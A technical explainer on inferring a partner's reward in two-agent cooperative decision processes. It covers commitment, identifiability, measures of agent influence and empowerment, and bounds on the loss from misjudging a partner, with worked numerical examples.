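# Inferring another agent's reward when it has little influence on a shared environment

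## Two agents in one environment, one of which knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. In the usual set-up, one agent acts and another only observes. For example, an expert pilot flies a remote-controlled helicopter, and a program later studies the recorded flights. In the two-agent version, the observer also acts in the same environment at the same time, and its actions change what the expert can do.

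*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) illustrates the problem with a maze. A person is trying to reach a target, and a machine can help by unlocking doors but does not know where the target is. The machine can infer the target only from the person's route, which depends on the doors it chose to unlock. If it unlocks doors on the wrong side of the maze, the person may never reach the target, and the machine may see little that would correct its mistake.

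The agent that knows the target is the *partner*, and the agent with the doors, which has to work the target out, is the *learner*. They share a goal, so neither bluffs or bargains. The problem is difficult only because the learner does not know what that goal is.

### The decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in a world with some chance in it. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend on the present state and the present action, and not on how the agent got there. The two-agent version has six parts:

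- a finite set of states S, such as the possible positions in the maze;
- a finite set of actions for the learner, A₁, such as the doors it can unlock;
- a finite set of actions for the partner, A₂, such as the directions it can walk;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), the chance that the next state is s′ when the present state is s, the learner does a and the partner does b;
- a reward r(s), a number attached to each state, which both agents share;
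- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for γ to the power t of its face value.

One can also read the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The reward here is *state-only*, meaning it depends on the state the agents reach and not on the actions they took to reach it.

The partner knows everything on this list, and the learner knows everything except the reward. The learner also does not see the rewards the pair collects, so it cannot find the target by trial and error. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game with the same asymmetry, played by a human who knows the reward and a robot that does not.

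A very small maze makes the definitions concrete. Take three cells in a row, with a cart in the middle one and a door on either side of it. At every step the learner unlocks one of the two doors and the partner pushes the cart left or right. A push against a locked door does nothing. A push through an unlocked door succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the cart stays where it is. The right-hand cell is worth 1, the left-hand cell and the middle are worth 0, and nothing more happens once the cart has reached either end. Let γ be 0.9. (The 0.8 and the 0.9 come from a one-agent corridor in Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on how game theory and reinforcement learning correspond; the doors are an addition.)

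A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner's policy is π₁(a | s) and the partner's is π₂(b | s).

The *value* of a state is the discounted reward that the pair can expect from there on if both keep to their policies:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The *Q-value* of a pair of actions is what the two can expect if they take those actions now and go back to their policies afterwards:

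Q(s, a, b) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

Suppose the learner always unlocks the right-hand door and the partner always pushes right. The value of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), since a failed push leaves the cart where it started, so V = 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.878. If the learner instead unlocks either door with equal probability at each step, a push to the right succeeds four times in ten, and the value falls to 0.36 / 0.46, or about 0.783. If the learner always unlocks the left-hand door, the value is zero, even though the partner knows where the reward is.

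### Commitment, and the environment it creates

Kleine Büning and colleagues study a game played in episodes, and the order of play within each episode matters a lot. An episode goes as follows.

1. The learner fixes a policy for the whole episode and announces it. This is its *commitment*.
2. The partner sees the commitment and chooses its own policy in response.
3. The two policies run until the episode ends, and the learner observes what the partner did.

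In the generous form of step 3, the learner sees the partner's entire policy, including what the partner would have done in states that never came up. This is a fair approximation if the episode is very long or if the learner repeats the same commitment many times. In the realistic form, the learner sees a single trajectory of states and actions.

Game theorists know this arrangement, in which one player moves first and the other replies with full knowledge of the move, as a Stackelberg game. Its great convenience is that it turns the partner's side of the problem into an ordinary one-agent problem. Once the partner knows π₁, it can average over whatever the learner is going to do:

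T(s′ | s, b) = Σ π₁(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summing over the learner's actions a.

The learner's action no longer appears, so the partner faces a Markov decision process with one agent, defined by a set of states, a set of actions for the partner, transition probabilities T, a reward and a discount factor. This is the *induced environment*. In the corridor, if the learner unlocks the right-hand door with probability p, a push to the right works with probability 0.8 × p and a push to the left with probability 0.8 × (1 − p). The partner need not consider the learner any further. Its Q-values now depend only on the state and its own action, so Q(s, a, b) becomes Q(s, b), the average over the learner's actions.

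Because the reward depends only on the state, a new commitment changes T but not r. The learner can therefore put the partner in different environments while the reward it is trying to infer stays fixed. This is why Kleine Büning and colleagues describe the learner as a designer of environments.

The averaging step requires the learner's policy to be fixed. Garrido-Merchán stresses that researchers often treat other agents as part of the environment, which is exactly right when those agents' policies are fixed and wrong when they change through learning. Here the learner commits to a policy for each episode and changes it only between episodes, so the policy is fixed within each episode.

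The learner loses nothing by moving first if the partner replies optimally. Suppose the learner commits to its half of the best pair of policies the two could play. The partner's best reply does at least as well as the other half of that pair, and no other pair can do better, so the two reach the joint optimum. However, the learner needs to know the reward to compute its half.

The assumption that the learner announces its complete policy in advance is a strong one when people work with machines. A person walking through a building, for example, rarely has a full description of which doors will open and when. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the partner sees the learner's actions only as they happen.

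### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the one-agent problem to machine learning, partly to model human and animal behaviour. According to Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell also argued that a reward transfers better than a policy. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it still describes what is worth doing. This argument is especially relevant with two agents, since the learner has different actions from its partner and could not copy the partner's policy.

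Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards that could lie behind a given policy. A reward is *feasible* if the observed behaviour would be optimal under it. Kleine Büning and colleagues carry the characterisation over to the induced environment. Take a candidate reward, and let V be the value that the two observed policies would have if the candidate were correct. Suppose for simplicity that the partner picks a single action π₂(s) in each state. Then the candidate is feasible exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action b,

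Σ T(s′ | s, π₂(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, b) V(s′).

In words, the partner's chosen action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to.

Far too many rewards pass this test. A reward that is the same in every state, which describes a partner that cares about nothing, is always feasible, because V is then the same everywhere and the two sides are equal whatever the partner does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation that the problem is ill-posed to Russell's abstract, while Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing it. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the feasible rewards, preferring one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from alternative policies.

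Like constant rewards, *positive affine transformations* of the true reward also fit the partner's behaviour. These transformations multiply the reward by a positive number λ and add a constant c in every state, which changes every value V(s) to λV(s) + c / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, adding 1 to the reward everywhere adds 10 to every value. Comparisons between policies stay the same, so an optimal partner's behaviour cannot distinguish the original reward from the transformed one. This ambiguity is harmless because all these rewards have the same best policies. A reward therefore counts as *identifiable* if behaviour determines it up to changes that leave the best policy the same.

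The rewards in Kleine Büning and colleagues' family all induce the same optimal joint policy only if λ > 0, although they write the family with λ ≥ 0 and say this of every member. At λ = 0 the reward is constant, so a learner that settled on it would have no reason to unlock one door rather than another.

Ambiguity is harmful when two rewards imply the same behaviour for the partner in the environment where the learner watched it, but different behaviour elsewhere. In the corridor, when the learner always unlocks the right-hand door, the partner pushes right. This fits a reward of 1 on the right and nothing on the left, but it fits equally well with 1 on the right and 100 on the left, because the left-hand door is locked and the partner cannot reach the 100. A learner that settles for the first reading will keep unlocking the right-hand door and keep seeing behaviour consistent with that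 reading.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the learner in this example already knows the partner's policy perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make the general point in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that many rewards fit the same behaviour under each of the standard assumptions about how behaviour relates to reward. These rewards can lead to different policies in a new environment.

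### Partners that make mistakes

So far the partner has been *optimal*: it always plays a best response to the learner's commitment. People do not, and a single slip by a supposedly optimal partner could rule out the true reward. The usual repair is to let the partner be *Boltzmann-rational*, so that it chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best:

π₂(b | s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, b)).

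Here Q(s, b) is the value of taking action b now, in the induced environment, and playing optimally afterwards. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how reliable the partner is. At β = 0 it picks actions uniformly at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimal play. Economists and cognitive scientists use the same model of choice. Oddly, the partner can err at every step but evaluates each action as though it would never err again.

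In the corridor, suppose β is 10 and the learner always unlocks the right-hand door. Pushing right is worth 0.878, and pushing left is worth 0.790 because it only wastes a step against a locked door. The partner therefore pushes right only about 71% of the time. If the learner tosses its coin instead, pushing right is worth 0.783, but pushing left is worth just 0.423, since the left-hand door may be open and the cart may end up permanently in a worthless cell. The partner now pushes right about 97% of the time. The partner itself is the same in both cases, but pushing left instead of right loses 0.088 in the first and 0.360 in the second.

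This sensitivity helps the learner. A constant reward no longer explains all behaviour, because a Boltzmann-rational partner with nothing to gain would choose each action equally often. The partner's mistakes also help the learner infer how much one outcome matters relative to another, which an optimal partner's choices in a single environment often leave open. Some ambiguity remains, because adding a constant to the reward still does not change behaviour. Doubling the reward also has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so a learner that does not know how reliable its partner is cannot recover the scale of the reward.

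Planning is harder when the partner is Boltzmann-rational. With an optimal partner, one commitment by the learner is best from every starting state, but Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that this can fail with a Boltzmann-rational one. In their counterexample, the partner chooses between a good outcome and a side path, and the learner decides whether the side path ends in a modest reward or in nothing. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1, the modest reward is worth 0.5, there is no discounting, and β is 5. If the learner puts the modest reward on the side path, the partner takes that path more often, and the pair's expected reward is 0.962. If the learner leaves the side path empty, it is 0.993. But for a pair that starts on the side path, leaving it empty is worse, because they get 0 instead of 0.5.

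In the corridor, much depended on what the partner's actions could bring about. When pushing the wrong way did little harm, the partner did it more often, so its pushes were a weaker guide to where the reward lay. An agent's *influence* is, roughly, how much it can change the probabilities of the next state by switching its action. How does a partner's influence affect how harmful it is to misjudge the partner, and how likely the learner is to find out the reward?

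## How an agent's influence on the environment is measured

To put a number on an agent's influence, take one state, fix the other agent's action, and compare the next-state probabilities under two different actions of the agent in question. A common yardstick for two lists of probabilities p and q is the *L1 distance*:

‖p − q‖₁ = Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|, summing over the possible next states s′.

The distance is 0 if the two lists agree. It is 2 if they have no next state in common, because it is then the sum of all the probabilities in p and q, and each list sums to 1.

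Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, in *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017), define the influence of an agent in state s as the largest distance of this kind:

I(s) = max ‖P(· | s, a, b) − P(· | s, a′, b)‖₁,

where a and a′ are any two actions of that agent, b is any action of the other agent, and the maximum runs over all three. This is a best case for the agent twice over. It takes the two actions whose effects differ most, and the action of the other agent under which they differ most.

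Suppose the cart is in the middle cell of the corridor and the learner unlocks the right-hand door. If the partner pushes right, the cart moves right with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. If the partner pushes left, the cart always stays put. The two lists of probabilities differ by 0.8 at the right-hand cell and by 0.8 at the middle cell, so the distance between them is 1.6. Unlocking the left-hand door also gives 1.6, so the partner's influence in the middle cell is 1.6. Its influence in the end cells is 0 because nothing more happens there.

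The learner's influence in the middle cell is also 1.6, because switching doors while the partner pushes right makes the same difference. The agents therefore don't divide a fixed total of influence between them. For example, two people might each control one switch for a staircase light that is on when both switches are in the same position. Each person has an influence of 2, because whatever the position of one switch, the other determines whether the light is on.

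### Actual and believed influence

The two agents in the 2017 paper both know the reward, but they may disagree about the transition probabilities. Dimitrakakis and colleagues have in mind a self-driving car whose human driver can override it. The driver gives rare events too much weight, so takes over when it would be better not to. Agent 1, the car, has the correct model and commits to a policy first. Agent 2, the driver, then plays the best response according to its own model.

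Because there are two models, influence needs two indices. In I₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎(s), i is the agent whose action changes and j is the agent whose model supplies the probabilities. I₍₁,₁₎ is the car's actual influence, because the car's model is correct, and I₍₁,₂₎ is the influence that the driver thinks the car has. Dimitrakakis and colleagues call the latter "perceived" influence. *Believed influence* is a slightly wider term for the influence an agent has according to a model that may be wrong. It includes I₍₂,₂₎, the influence that the driver thinks they have themselves.

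An agent's actual influence and believed influence can be completely different. An office worker who turns a thermostat with a cut wire has no actual influence on the temperature, but the worker's believed influence may be close to 2. This belief determines how the worker uses the dial, and an observer has to infer the worker's reward from that behaviour.

### A ratio, a maximum and a factor of two

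Two papers from 2019 measure influence in slightly different ways. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an AI agent whose human partner changes policy from one episode to the next. They want to know how much the transitions move for a given change in the partner's policy, so they define influence as a ratio:

I₂ = sup ‖P(π₁, π₂) − P(π₁, π₂′)‖ / ‖π₂ − π₂′‖.

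Here P(π₁, π₂) gives the transition probabilities after averaging over both agents' policies. Each norm is the largest L1 distance in any state. The supremum (in effect the maximum) is taken over every learner policy π₁ and every pair of different partner policies. Radanovic and colleagues prove that the ratio lies between 0 and 1. They note in a footnote that their notion is similar to the 2017 one but not the same.

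If we take the largest influence over all states, the two differ only by a factor of two. We call this largest influence I.

The ratio can reach I/2. An example uses the state s, the learner action b and the partner actions a and a′ that produce I. The learner always plays b in s. The two partner policies differ only in s, where one always plays a and the other always plays a′. The transitions then change by I, and the policies change by 2 because they have no action in common in s.

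The ratio also cannot exceed I/2. Changing the policy in a state moves probability δ from some actions to others, so the L1 distance between the old and new policies is 2δ. The move shifts the transitions by at most δ × I, and averaging over the learner's actions cannot make the shift larger. Dividing δ × I by 2δ gives the bound of I/2.

Half the L1 distance is called the *total variation distance*. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the corridor it is 0.8, because the event "the cart is now on the right" has probability 0.8 after one push and 0 after the other. Roland Dobrushin showed that the ratio equals the largest total variation distance, and *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (2018) states this result for any process that turns an input into a random output.

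Dobrushin's coefficient also limits how much any single choice can affect an agent's future reward, so an agent with little influence has little at stake in each choice. A lemma in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) implies that if the best and worst next states differ in value by D, the expected next-state values of any two actions differ by at most the coefficient times D.

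Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, keep the L1 distance but use only the largest of the per-state influences. They state that this number lies between 0 and 1, but their formula gives 2 for the staircase light. Either the formula needs a factor of one half or the range should be 0 to 2. An agent with no influence scores 0 either way, but a score of 1 is the maximum on the 0-to-1 scale and only half the maximum on the 0-to-2 scale.

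Kleine Büning and colleagues also use the single maximum, and write that both 2019 papers adopted it from the 2017 paper. But Radanovic and colleagues' 2019 measure differs from the 2017 one by a factor of two.

The same factor also appears in the 2017 paper. Dimitrakakis and colleagues measure the effect of a policy change by multiplying the L1 distance between the old and new policies in each state by the agent's influence there, and taking the largest product. This measure sensibly ignores policy changes in states where the agent has no influence. But when an agent with full influence (2) changes its policy completely (distance 2), the product is 4, although the L1 distance between two next-state distributions is at most 2. The product is always at least twice the change in transition probabilities that it is meant to measure.

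### An example with two states

Influence is hard to study in the corridor because the learner's doors and the partner's pushes only work together. A simpler environment lets us adjust each agent's influence separately.

There are two states, L and R. At each step the learner plays x and the partner plays y, and each of these is either +1 or −1. The next state is L with probability

1/2 + λx/2 + εy/2,

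and otherwise it is R. The numbers λ and ε are at least 0, and λ + ε is at most 1, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The present state has no effect on the next one. One of the two states carries a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and only the partner knows which is which.

If the partner switches from −1 to +1, the probability of L rises by ε and the probability of R falls by ε. The partner's influence, measured as the L1 distance between these two distributions, is therefore 2ε, whatever the learner plays. The learner's influence is likewise 2λ. If λ is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the learner's influence is 1.2 and the partner's is 0.2. The partner then chooses between an 85% and a 75% chance of L if the learner plays +1, and between 25% and 15% if the learner plays −1.

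The good state is worth exactly 1 more than the bad one, because which state the pair is in doesn't affect what happens afterwards. If the partner takes the wrong action, it therefore lowers the pair's expected discounted return by γε, which is 0.09 when γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1.

| Definition | Form | Range | Partner in the corridor | Partner in the two-state example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakakis and colleagues | one number per state | 0 to 2 | 1.6 in the middle, 0 at the ends | 2ε in both states |
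| Radanovic and colleagues | one ratio | 0 to 1 | 0.8 | ε |
| Ghosh and colleagues | one maximum | 0 to 2 (stated as 0 to 1) | 1.6 | 2ε |

In this example, λ and ε can add up to at most 1, so one agent can have a lot of influence only if the other has little. The staircase light shows that this limit doesn't apply to environments in general.

### What a worst-case, one-step number leaves out

All three definitions measure influence as the largest effect the agent can have in one step. This makes them convenient in proofs, since they give an upper bound on the effect of any single step. It also means that very different agents can have the same measured influence.

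Suppose that ε is 0, but that once in a thousand steps the pair passes through a third state in which the partner alone decides whether L or R comes next. The partner's influence is 0 in L and R and 2 in the third state, so the single maximum is 2, the same as for a partner that decided every step. The per-state definition distinguishes the two partners but does not reflect how often the third state occurs. An average over visits would be about 0.002, but no single average is correct, because the frequency of visits depends on the agents' policies, and the learner may be able to change it.

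The partner's influence also depends on what the learner commits to. Suppose the learner sets its staircase switch by tossing a fair coin. The light is then on with probability one half whatever the partner does, so the partner has no influence in the induced environment, even though it has the maximum influence of 2 against every fixed position of the learner's switch. Commitment can lower the partner's influence but never raise it above the worst-case figure, because averaging over the learner's actions can bring the next-state probabilities closer together but cannot push them further apart than in the worst case. In the two-state example, the partner's influence is 2ε under every commitment.

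Small effects can also add up. Suppose a marker on a long line moves right with probability 1/2 + εy/2 and left otherwise. With ε at 0.02, the partner's one-step influence is just 0.04. But after ten thousand steps the marker will be around 200 if the partner always played +1 and around −200 if it always played −1, give or take about 100. The L1 distance between those two outcome distributions is about 1.9. Effects can't add up this way in the two-state example, because each new state wipes out the effect of the last action. They also can't add up if the partner's influence is exactly zero in every state, unless the learner watches the partner's actions and responds to them, in which case the partner affects the world through the learner.

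Finally, the L1 distance treats all states alike, regardless of their value. If the partner in the two-state example can also freely turn a lamp on or off, and the state records whether the lamp is on, the partner's influence rises from 2ε to 2. This happens even though nobody gets any reward from the lamp and the partner has no more control over L and R than before.

In the corridor, the partner's influence in the middle cell of the induced environment is 1.6 if the learner always unlocks the right-hand door, but 0.8 if the learner tosses a coin to choose the door. Yet the Boltzmann-rational partner's pushes were a better guide to the reward when the learner tossed a coin, because a wrong push then risked more than a wasted step. So influence sets an upper limit on how much a partner's choice can matter, but the choice may matter far less than that to the partner.

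### Empowerment

There is a well-known alternative from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed in 2005 to measure an agent's control by treating its actions as signals sent into the world. An agent has a lot of control if someone could tell from the resulting state which action it took. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, give the one-step version for a state s as

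E(s) = max [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ], taking the maximum over all ways of choosing the action A at random.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The expression in brackets is the average amount of information that the next state S′ carries about the action. Strictly, S′ is what the agent's sensors register of the next state, so effects the agent cannot perceive do not count. A version for sequences of n actions can detect effects that build up. Salge and colleagues also distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the estimate it forms using its own model of the world, which is much like the distinction between actual and believed influence.

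When actions are deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent in an open grid that can step in four directions or stand still has an empowerment of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With walls on two sides, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Its L1 influence is 2 in both places, because two actions with different outcomes are enough to reach the maximum. Unlike L1 influence, empowerment therefore reflects how many different outcomes an agent can bring about.

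If the learner in the two-state example chooses x by tossing a fair coin, the partner's empowerment is 1 − h((1 + ε)/2), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when ε is 1, but only 0.0072 bits when ε is 0.1. For small ε it is close to 0.72 × ε², so halving ε halves the partner's influence but cuts its empowerment to a quarter. Unlike influence, empowerment in this example also depends on the learner's commitment. With ε at 0.1, λ at 0.6 and a learner that always plays +1, the partner's influence is still 0.2, but its empowerment rises to about 0.011 bits because the next state is less noisy.

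Neither empowerment nor L1 influence accounts for which states matter. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this for empowerment with a robot that can either let a person pursue any of four goals, or block the goals and hand over a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. Over three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment with the board and only 3.7 bits with the goals, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would hand over the board. L1 influence is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

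A measure of influence can count only the parts of the state that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that picks out the components an agent seeks to control. But someone has to choose those components, which is hard for a learner that does not know the reward.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that the sequence of states cannot reveal more about a person's goal than the person's empowerment over that period. This limit applies to an observer who sees only the states. The learner also sees the partner's actions, which can reveal the partner's goal even when the partner has almost no influence. In the two-state example with ε at 0.1 and a coin-tossing learner, the states reveal at most 0.0072 bits per step about which state carries the reward. A single action by an optimal partner fully reveals which state it is,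 because such a partner plays +1 if the reward is in L and −1 if it is in R, for any nonzero ε.

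## Proved limits on what is lost by misjudging a partner

An agent that can barely change what happens next can do little harm, however badly it chooses. The proof uses the partner's influence to bound how far a change in its policy can shift the next-state probabilities, and the discount factor to bound how much reward that shift can lose over time. Researchers have applied the argument to partners who misunderstand the environment, partners who keep changing their behaviour, and partners whose type the learner has to guess.

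### Partners with wrong beliefs about the environment

Dimitrakakis and colleagues call their model of the self-driving car and its driver a *multi-view decision process*. In this model, μ₁ denotes the learner's transition probabilities, which are correct, and μ₂ denotes the partner's, which may be wrong. The partner's reply to the learner's commitment depends on μ₂. Both agents know the reward, which lies between 0 and 1 in every state, so the learner doesn't need to infer it.

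The joint optimum is the most the pair can earn, and they would earn it if the learner could choose both policies. They may earn less under the learner's best commitment, even when it is chosen with full knowledge of μ₂. They may earn less still under a naive commitment, in which the learner plays its half of the joint optimum and trusts the partner to play the other half.

The staircase light shows how much the three can differ. Suppose each step with the light on is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the partner wrongly believes that the light is on when the two switches are in opposite positions. A naive learner puts its switch up and expects the partner to do the same, but the partner puts its switch down and the light stays off. Committing to "down" doesn't help, because the partner then chooses "up". The learner does best by setting its switch with a coin toss at every step, which keeps the light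 on half the time whatever the partner does. Leaving out the starting state, the joint optimum is worth 9, the coin toss 4.5 and the naive commitment 0.

Disagreement about transitions can cause as much difficulty as disagreement about goals. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player game over a set of states, including those where the players' interests conflict, can be rewritten as a multi-view decision process with a shared reward. Roughly, if two players want different outcomes, one can give each player a transition model in which that player's preferred outcome leads to the shared reward.

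Finding the learner's best commitment is therefore NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that always finds it. The best commitment may also depend on which states the pair visited earlier, not just the current one. Dimitrakakis and colleagues offer an approximate method that works backwards from the last step. For each action the partner could take in a state, the method finds the best random mixture of learner actions that would make the partner choose that action. It then keeps the best of these mixtures for that state.

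### From influence to a limit on loss

How much can a change in the partner's policy cost? Fix the learner's policy and let the partner switch from π₂ to π₂′. Write P and P′ for the resulting next-state probabilities, V and V′ for the resulting values, and PV for the average of V over the next state. Then V = r + γPV and V′ = r + γP′V′. Subtracting one from the other gives

V − V′ = γP(V − V′) + γ(P − P′)V′.

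The first term on the right is the gap in value passed back from later steps, and the second is the new gap at this step. Let G be the largest gap in any state. The first term is at most γG, so G is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest new gap.

To limit the new gap, let c be the largest L1 distance between P and P′ in any state. Going from one list of probabilities to the other moves at most c/2 of probability between next states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the new gap is at most γ × (c/2) / (1 − γ). Together,

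G ≤ γc / (2(1 − γ)²).

This is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to measure the harm done by planning with an inaccurate model.

The last step brings in influence. Let D be Dimitrakakis and colleagues' distance between two policies, the largest product of L1 distance and influence in any state. Their lemma is

G ≤ γD / (1 − γ)².

This kind of result is a Lipschitz condition, which means the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The published constant is larger than it needs to be. D is always at least 2c, so the derivation above gives γD / (4(1 − γ)²), a quarter of the published limit.

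We can test the lemma on the two-state example, in which the partner's action shifts the probability of the good state by ε. Suppose the partner always errs, perhaps because it mistakes each of its two actions' effects for the other's. The probability of reaching the good state is then ε lower at every step, so the pair loses γε/(1 − γ) in total value, or 9ε when γ is 0.9. The L1 distance between the right and wrong policies is 2 and the partner's influence is 2ε, so D in the lemma is 4ε. Since γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, the lemma gives a limit of 360ε, forty times the actual loss. The total value of any policy is at most 10, so the limit exceeds any possible loss once ε is above about 0.03.

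One conference reviewer of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues complained that it gave no intuition for how tight these limits were, and another could not tell whether they were non-trivial. In this example, they are non-trivial only when the partner is very weak.

Seven years later, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found part of the slack. The usual argument allows a fresh c/2 of probability to go astray at every step. After enough steps, more than all of the probability has gone astray, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap*, the share of probability on which the two processes still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − c/2 of it, so it shrinks towards zero but never falls below. For a shared reward, their limit is

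1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − c/2)),

which comes to 90ε/(1 + 9ε) in the two-state example.

| ε | Actual loss | Lobel and Parr | Simulation lemma | Dimitrakakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9 | 36 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 90 | 360 |

Lobel and Parr also prove that no tighter limit can be derived from c and γ alone. Their worst case has one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a second that gives no reward and has no exit. In one version of the environment the first state also has no exit, while in the other it leads to the second with probability c/2 at each step.

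Suppose a partner's wrong action opens such a leak with probability ε. Its influence is 2ε, as in the two-state example. But at ε = 0.01, the pair loses 0.83 rather than 0.09 if the partner always errs, because each mistake may be permanent. In the two-state example, a mistake loses one step's reward and has no effect after the next step. The limits have to cover both cases, which accounts for most of the remaining gap in the table.

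If we know that the best and worst states differ in value by only v, we can replace 1/(1 − γ) with v in the derivation, and the limit becomes γcv / (2(1 − γ)). In the two-state example, v is 1 and the limit is 9ε, which equals the exact loss. However, v depends on the reward, so a learner that is still inferring the reward can't simply look it up.

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same dependence in a related problem. It bounds the loss from planning for the members of a large population as if they did not affect one another. The part of the error due to weak interaction grows linearly with the strength of the interaction and disappears when the transitions no longer depend on the population. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) still uses the simulation lemma in its ordinary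 form. It cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that improvements must now come from training models for a better objective, since analyzing the lemma more tightly would improve the bound little.

### Whose influence counts

The learner can now work out what it risks by ignoring the partner's wrong beliefs. A first limit uses only the size of the disagreement. If μ₁ and μ₂ differ by at most m in L1 distance, for any state and any pair of actions, the naive commitment falls short of the joint optimum by at most

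2γm / (1 − γ)².

The reason is that the partner's reply is at least as good as the desired reply according to μ₂. It can therefore be worse according to μ₁ only to the extent that the two models value the same policies differently. The simulation lemma limits that difference, and the argument uses it twice, once for each reply. (Used this way, it gives γm/(1 − γ)², half the published figure.)

This limit can be far higher than the actual loss. Suppose the partner in the two-state example understands its own actions but gets the effects of the learner's actions backwards. With λ at 0.6, the two models differ by 1.2 and the limit is 216, but the actual loss is zero because the partner's best action doesn't depend on what the learner does.

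Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore give a second limit, which follows directly from their lemma. The loss is at most γ/(1 − γ)² times the distance D between the partner's actual reply and the desired one. In this example the two replies are the same, so D is zero.

The influence in D is the partner's *actual* influence, calculated from μ₁. The influence the partner believes it has affects which reply it chooses, but not how much harm the reply can do. A learner that knows the right temperature can therefore safely ignore the office worker with the disconnected thermostat. The theorem does not cover a learner that hopes to infer the right temperature from the worker's use of the dial.

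### When it pays to know the partner's beliefs

By definition, a learner that knows μ₂ can do at least as well as one that doesn't. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also give a condition under which it does strictly better.

The learner starts from the naive commitment and the partner's actual reply to it. Δ is what the learner would gain by switching to its own best response to that reply if the partner kept playing the same way. But the partner may change its reply, as in the staircase light example, so the learner switches only partway, playing the naive policy with probability α and the new policy with probability 1 − α.

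Three more quantities decide how far it can go. Let δ be the margin by which the partner, according to μ₂, prefers its present reply to any other deterministic policy. Let D₁ be the distance between the learner's two policies weighted by the learner's actual influence, and D₂ the same distance weighted by the influence that the partner thinks the learner has. By the lemma, moving a fraction 1 − α of the way changes the partner's estimate of any policy's value by at most (1 − α)γD₂/(1 − γ)². As long as this is no more than δ/2, no other policy can overtake the partner's present one. Again by the lemma, stopping short of the full switch costs the learner at most αγD₁/(1 − γ)². Going as far as the margin allows therefore gains at least

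Δ − γD₁/(1 − γ)² + (δ/2) × (D₁/D₂).

The last term is large if the partner has a strong preference for what it is doing, or if the learner has much more influence than the partner thinks. A partner that believes the learner's actions hardly matter will not react when the learner changes them, so the learner is free to adapt.

The formula gives a weak guarantee. By the lemma, Δ is at most γD₁/(1 − γ)², so the first two terms add up to at most zero. With the sharper constant from the simulation lemma, Δ is at most a quarter of that amount, so the guarantee is positive only if the learner can go more than three quarters of the way without provoking a reaction. With the staircase light, Δ is 9, γD₁/(1 − γ)² is 360, D₁ and D₂ are equal, and δ is at most 10. The guaranteed gain is therefore −346 at best, although a learner that knows the partner's mistake can gain 4.5. In the two-state example,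 the learner's best action is the same whatever the partner does, so Δ is zero and knowing μ₂ does not increase the learner's gain.

### Paying a partner with wrong beliefs

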